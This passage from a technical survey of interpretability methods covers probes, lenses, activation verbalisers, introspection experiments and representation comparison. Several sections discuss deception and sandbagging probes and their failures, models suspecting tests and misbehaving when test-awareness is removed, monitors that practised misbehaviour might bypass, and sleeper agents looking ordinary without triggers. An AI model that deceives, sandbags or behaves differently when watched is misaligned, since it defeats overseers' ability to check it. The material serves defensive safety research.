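| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but could memorise almost anything. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

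Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, would rank it last among the methods compared, but the paper's other tests favored it. Hewitt and Liang assumed that success on random tags is due to the probe alone, but activations that identify words clearly also make those tags easier to learn.

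Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another measure in 2020, called description length. Imagine sending the labels, in as few bits as possible, to somebody who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first block of *n* labels without help, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to compress the next block, retrains on both, and continues. With *K* possible labels, the total cost is

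*L* = *n* log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | their activations)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. When the activations lay out the property plainly, the probe predicts well after a few examples and *L* is small. Memorising word by word takes many examples, so *L* is large even if the final accuracy is the same.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought would recover the answer. Activations from earlier positions recover it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an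 average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

A probe may also learn a property that happens to accompany the intended one, and neither selectivity nor description length will reveal this. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a cruder case in a dataset for telling AI text from human text. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the classifier responded most strongly to punctuation. Only test data that breaks the link between the two properties can expose this error, as McCoy and colleagues' sentences did for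 word overlap.

### Deception probes outside their training data

Most recent deception probes use instruction pairs. Researchers write the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Researchers withhold the statement's last few tokens from the probe so that it can't simply learn whether the statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to reach AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Those probes also flagged fiction and role play as deception.

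Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. They also trained probes with instructions written for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC for five of the datasets and the average across all ten.

| Test data | General instructions | Best specific instructions |
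|---|---|---|
| Game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On lies about known facts, the general probe did worse than guessing because it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The scores in the right-hand column are also inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked one probe for all ten datasets in advance, the average was 0.721. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses within each dataset, but it may differ between datasets, and in some cases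 it may have little to do with deception.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for one detector, and that developers should train probes for the specific threats they worry about. In their analysis of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the set of training facts each explained less than 3%.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give a more hopeful explanation. They argue that an ordinary probe relies on surface features of its training data, although the activations also contain a more abstract contrast that does transfer. They broke the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components and trained probes on only a few of them. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes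 trained on those datasets. Finding those components without the test data is difficult. They had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, perhaps because sandbagging either shares less with the training data or is harder to recognise from examples.

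### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, probes built on their features should need less data and transfer better than probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations.

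To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested whether a practitioner would benefit from adding the autoencoder probe to the standard methods and choosing among them all on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, practitioners would have chosen the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average test score would have fallen slightly. The overall conclusion was the same when the training data had very few examples, imbalanced classes or some wrong labels. When the test data came from a different distribution, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature achieved an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

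Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage when they used each feature's maximum strength over the whole text instead of its strength at the last token. With that change, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes beat plain probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the plain probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the plain probes use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7%, which showed that most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

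In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes transferred better to new kinds of prompt than probes trained on sparse autoencoder features, and the team later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

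Some evidence favours autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gallifant and others in which autoencoder probes with several modifications did better on safety-related data, though only against plain probes that read a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the labels in a standard grammar dataset were wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, one autoencoder feature matched the corrected labels considerably better than logistic regression did. Autoencoders can also suggest properties that nobody thought to label, which the win rates don't measure because they cover only labelled properties.

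### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens also makes suggestions, and needs no labels. It relies on the fact that the model already has a way to turn its final activations into words. The unembedding matrix *W*_U converts the last residual stream vector into one logit per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the residual stream *h*_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

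logit lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*_ℓ))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens, as if the model had stopped computing at that layer. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, and the assumption becomes less accurate further from the output.

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ))

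Researchers train the matrix *A*_ℓ and the vector *b*_ℓ so that the lens's output matches the model's actual output as closely as possible. This training makes it the best of these lenses for predicting the model's output from an early layer. But because the lens is trained to predict the answer, it can give that answer without showing the steps that lead to it, just as a trained probe can learn a task itself.

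### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected the logit lens in another way. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on what happens to the output when an activation changes slightly. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how much each entry of the final vector moves when each entry of *h*_ℓ moves. The researchers at Anthropic averaged these tables over 1,000 text excerpts, over every position *t* and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards:

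*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

J-lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ))

Setting *J*_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging separates what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, from the activation's role in one particular text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as an average over the model's anticipated future outputs and finds that its readouts mostly concern the near future and a small number of concepts.

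On a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out a planet and then its colour, the top J-lens token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" across successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before them it gave only fragments of words. The tuned lens skipped the planet and gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step. The J-lens recovered the step most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was sometimes small. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so judging the lenses by that measure reverses the ranking.

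### Anthropic's workspace findings

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain's many specialised processes run mostly outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

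Every vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token. The paper defines the J-space as the set of activations built from a small number of these vectors, usually up to 25. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, but has a large influence on some tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the "spider" vector with an equal amount of the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

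In another experiment, the researchers built a difference-of-means probe for the unspoken step in 90 such prompts and split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping along the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed so that the change could not re-enter it. Most of what the probe picked up therefore carried information about the unspoken step but had little direct influence on this reasoning.

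The J-space matters for some uses of a piece of information and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like this continuation automatic. They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but left accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification nearly unchanged. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

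Outside support for these findings is still limited. Anthropic published the paper with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* points out that the J-space is at best an approximation to whatever working memory the model has. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and it can only name single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether the lens or the model is responsible. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model, since well-practised misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass it.

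### The J++ lens and a test on evaluation awareness

In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version called the J++ lens. The original average gives every position equal weight, and some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The new method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian *J*_ℓ,*c* for each cluster *c*, and combines them with learned weights α_*c*:

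*J*⁺⁺_ℓ = Σ_*c* α_*c* *J*_ℓ,*c*

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, following an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens. It still has one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers unspoken steps more reliably than either predecessor, but ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

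Anthropic's researchers had found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens readouts of models being tested, and removing these sometimes made the models behave badly when they otherwise had not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how well the original J-lens detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested, across many prompts. The researchers studied a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known property. They used J-lens readouts from just before the response to predict whether the model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.717, with an AUC of 0.821 on everyday conversations but only 0.516 on the hardest benchmark. The absence of "fake"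 from a readout is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

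## Using language models to describe activations in words

A lens returns a ranked list of single tokens, which can't express a thought such as "this user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Several methods therefore give activations to a language model, which describes them in sentences. The model under study is called the target, and the model that writes the description is called the verbaliser. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target, since a copy already works with the same kind of activations. A language model will write fluent text whatever it receives, so it is hard to tell whether a description comes from the activation.

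### Patchscopes

The simplest method, from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), needs no training. It runs the target model on one text, copies an activation *h*, and pastes *h* over the activation of a placeholder token in a second prompt. The model then continues from that layer. The second prompt determines what is tested. For example, pasting *h* over the activation at X in "The capital of X is" tests whether a country's capital can be decoded from its activation. The logit lens is the special case in which *h* goes straight into the last layer.

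The method decoded activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great" as Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. It did significantly better than trained probes on six of 12 tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five others.

Once pasted, the activation can't receive any more information from its original text. But the researchers point out that the layers after the paste can add information the activation didn't contain. If the model answers "Paris", for example, the activation may have held only "France".

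The model was also never trained on activations inserted in this way, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the second prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations averaged over a document. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When prompted with the opening of a scientific abstract, it produced continuations that carried some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

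### LatentQA and activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. In their data, the target receives an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and then has a conversation. Another language model writes questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour, such as its tone. The verbaliser receives the activations and a question, and is trained to produce the written answer. Some of the activations come only from the conversation, not the instruction.

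Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this format but trained on about a million more varied examples. They added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the verbaliser receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. The resulting verbaliser is called an activation oracle. Its prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder per activation, and a question. At each placeholder, whose own activation is *h*, the researchers add the recorded activation *v*, rescaled to the length of *h*:

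*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The researchers tested the oracles on tasks unlike the training data. One task used copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It also did well on seven classification datasets kept out of training, where an untrained verbaliser scored close to chance.

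Activation oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes these problems partly to the training data and proposes using better conversations, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers at once.

### Natural language autoencoders

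Question-answering verbalisers can train only on activations whose content somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. The reconstructor *R* sees only the text and tries to produce *h* again. Training minimises the average of

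‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

with every activation scaled to length 1. The idea is that a text which leaves out or misstates something important will lead the reconstructor astray, so the error can serve as a grade for any description without a human label. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

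Zero means that the text is no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and first trained both models on its summaries. They also penalised later drift from this starting point. Training on the summaries gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

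The descriptions are most useful when investigators don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The autoencoders also helped automated investigators in an auditing contest. However, they take a lot of compute, because each activation needs about 500 tokens of description.

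### Asking a model about its own state

Asking the target model itself would take fewer resources, but models learn from a great deal of human writing about inner life and can produce convincing self-reports without examining their internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by inserting a known state for the model to report. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

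A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials over 50 random words, at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the released Claude models reported none in 100 trials. The true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, far below 20%. Injecting the concept vectors also did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had so many false positives that they showed no net success.

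In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the activations before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it intended, and that the reasons it gives can be false.

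Several groups repeated the injection experiment in 2026 on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected the concept only during the first turn of the conversation and still found signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B in 100 trials each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It did best on concrete, distinctive words such as "garlic" and never detected "irony" or "karma". Opus 4.1, by contrast, had done best on abstract nouns.

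Models can detect an injected concept more easily than they can name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also reproduced the detection result, but found that models often could not name the injected concept and made one up. Gemma named the right concept in only about two-thirds of detections, even for the concepts it detected most reliably.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but questions whether the model represents its own state or simply reacts to something irregular and reports it. The second reading is supported by a finding, cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. Training can make detection much better, and one fine-tuned Qwen model reached 95.5% with no false positives. This shows that a model can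 learn the skill, but not whether ordinary models have it.

### Invented descriptions and the checks against them

A verbaliser can give a correct answer without using any information about how the target model processed its input. It may recover the input text from the activations and infer the answer from that text alone. It may also fill gaps with information from its own training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested the first possibility by giving the verbaliser the target's input text instead of its activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, and the table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

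| Model | Text only | LatentQA training | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser uses any information beyond the input text. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. Answering questions from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the tasks.

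A better test needs facts that exist only in the target's weights. Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people, then gave them only a name as input. When the people's attributes, such as favourite foods and countries, were invented too, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero. They then reversed the test by planting the facts only in the verbaliser. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, because the target's weights didn't contain the facts. The LatentQA verbaliser instead gave the planted answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, so it was attributing facts from its own weights to the target.

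Karvonen and colleagues answered with a similar test that randomly assigned real attributes to invented people. The oracle had not been trained on activations from the altered targets. On models with public weights, its accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Oracles can evidently recover some facts that appear neither in the input nor in their own training, but they miss most of them. The altered targets themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly. However, the activations may not hold these facts in an easily readable form, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

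Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that contain many made-up claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of their claims, though this count may include harmless guesses about what comes next. For a passage giving a singer's real name, one description gave three different wrong names. However, a separate language model that read only the descriptions correctly answered 79–86% of classification questions about the texts.

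To check that the descriptions conveyed more than the topic, Lek and colleagues compared each with the description of a nearly identical text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of their own training runs, the correct description made the right answer 2 to 3 times as likely as the mismatched one did, and this soon rose, typically to 3 to 11 times. False claims and bad writing also increased as reconstruction improved in these runs, which covered three models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training.

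A false claim can improve reconstruction if it helps identify the activation. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text concerns Korean history. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, therefore argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description is sufficient to pick out the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an extreme case, starting training from deliberately implausible summaries, such as a description of dogs for a baking recipe. After training, 99.3% of the statements were still implausible, but the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with normal summaries.

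The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve for a description *z* is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

where μ(*z*) is the mean of all activations that fit the description. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the remaining two cancel out, so the mean is zero and the error stays at 2, as if there were no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up with the help of the text. "Horizontal" then helps, because it excludes candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. In their tests, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

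Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting a description's themes more than its details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. In the rhyme about a rabbit, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, but this might only mean that the edit promoted the word "mouse". In a second case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not supply the answer.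 However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

There is no known right answer for whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when the suspicion should. They sampled descriptions at 50 tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those the responses themselves never mentioned a suspicion. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of responses flagged or left it unchanged, but a verbaliser that merely recognised benchmark-like text would pass that check too. Steering is stronger evidence because it does not change the prompt. Pushing the activations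 towards or away from "this is a test" moved the flagging rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare conditions, since it does not measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

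## Comparing representations between models

A finding about one model's activations may not hold for another model. For instance, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B differed in which injected concepts they detected best. Two models can differ in size or training data, or only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and that even broad findings can depend on the seed. Yet *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* lists the universality of features and circuits across models among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

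Researchers can test this assumption by repeating an experiment on other models or by comparing the models' activations directly. They can't compare activations number by number, because the 40th neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the activation vectors may differ in length.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, since one person's neurons don't correspond one to one with another's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing how each system relates the inputs to one another. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare computer vision models with a visual area of the brain. The study recorded each system's responses to 96 stimuli, half of them animate, and calculated the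 dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli as 1 minus the correlation between the two responses. This gave a 96 × 96 table for each model and each brain region.

The investigator then correlates the tables. As *Representational geometry* explains, this does not require matching the units of one system to those of the other. The two systems only have to respond to the same inputs, or to matched ones such as a photograph and its caption.

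### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of similarities, but measures similarity with dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let *X* hold one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* hold the other model's activations for the same inputs. After subtracting the mean from every column, the linear version is

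CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that three invented models, each with two neurons, respond to three words as follows:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| car | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |

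Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees. No neuron has the same values in both, but the distances between the words are identical and CKA is exactly 1. Model C separates animals from cars but gives "dog" and "cat" the same activation, and its CKA with A is still 0.95. Multiplying C's first column by each of A's columns, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for A's first column and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for its second. The numerator is therefore 6² + 0² = 36. The denominator is √40 × 6, or about 37.9, and dividing 36 by this gives 0.95.

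Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to stay the same under rotation, because the choice of axes in a network is largely arbitrary. Some older measures also ignore any stretching of the axes. Such a measure can't distinguish between networks that have at least as many neurons as there are example inputs, unless some activations are redundant.

To test CKA, the researchers trained ten copies of an image classifier from different seeds and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar layer. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation, which ignore most or all stretching. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

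### What a high score can hide

Model C scored highly because linear CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the same effect when they compared image models with language models on photographs and their descriptions. Three directions carried 80% of the CKA weight. RSA agreement was 0.75 on those three alone but fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The weaker directions were much the same between two image models, or between two language models, so they weren't just noise.

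Using few inputs also raises the score. Shuffling model C's rows so that its words no longer match model A's still leaves an average CKA of 0.63 between the two models. Real studies use more inputs, but also far more neurons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for unrelated random activations with *n* inputs and *d* neurons, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Wider models can therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper models can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score.

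Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

*s*_corrected = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that shuffling could easily produce scores 0.

Even a corrected score doesn't show that two models behave alike. If model A's next layer reads only the second neuron, A's output can depend on whether the word was "dog" or "cat", which is impossible for C. The score also covers only the inputs in the comparison, so a sleeper agent and an ordinary model might look nearly identical on prompts that lack the trigger. Conversely, stretching a layer's activations and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate can lower a network's CKA with the original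 without changing its behaviour.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall. Images and text would both be shadows of the same world. The researchers argued that only a few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find them.

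Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours. For each photograph, it finds the *k* most similar photographs according to the image model, and for the matching caption, the *k* most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. On 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10, language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image models.

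Gröger and colleagues repeated this with their correction on 204 pairs of models. The correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, meaning that much of the apparent convergence by that measure came from the models' width and depth. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

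Koepke and colleagues objected that even the neighbour result shows only coarse agreement. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and two models may agree on them only because so small a collection contains nothing closer. Given millions of photographs, an image model might match a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement between an image model and a language model at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead set *k* to 1% of the collection, agreement between image and language models held steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

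Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with an image model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions, 0.66 with careful human descriptions, and 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation. The best agreement between image and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. These results support the original trend, but they also use ten neighbours out of 1,024, so they don't resolve the objection about detail.

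Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the shared structure affects what models do. They used J-lens vectors, the directions that make a model more likely to output a given word. Across 23 language models from five families, the arrangement of these vectors in late layers had an average CKA of 0.78 between families, compared with 0.64 for the models' output word vectors alone and 0.002 after shuffling the words. They then fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's using some words and tested it on others. Between language models, the rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

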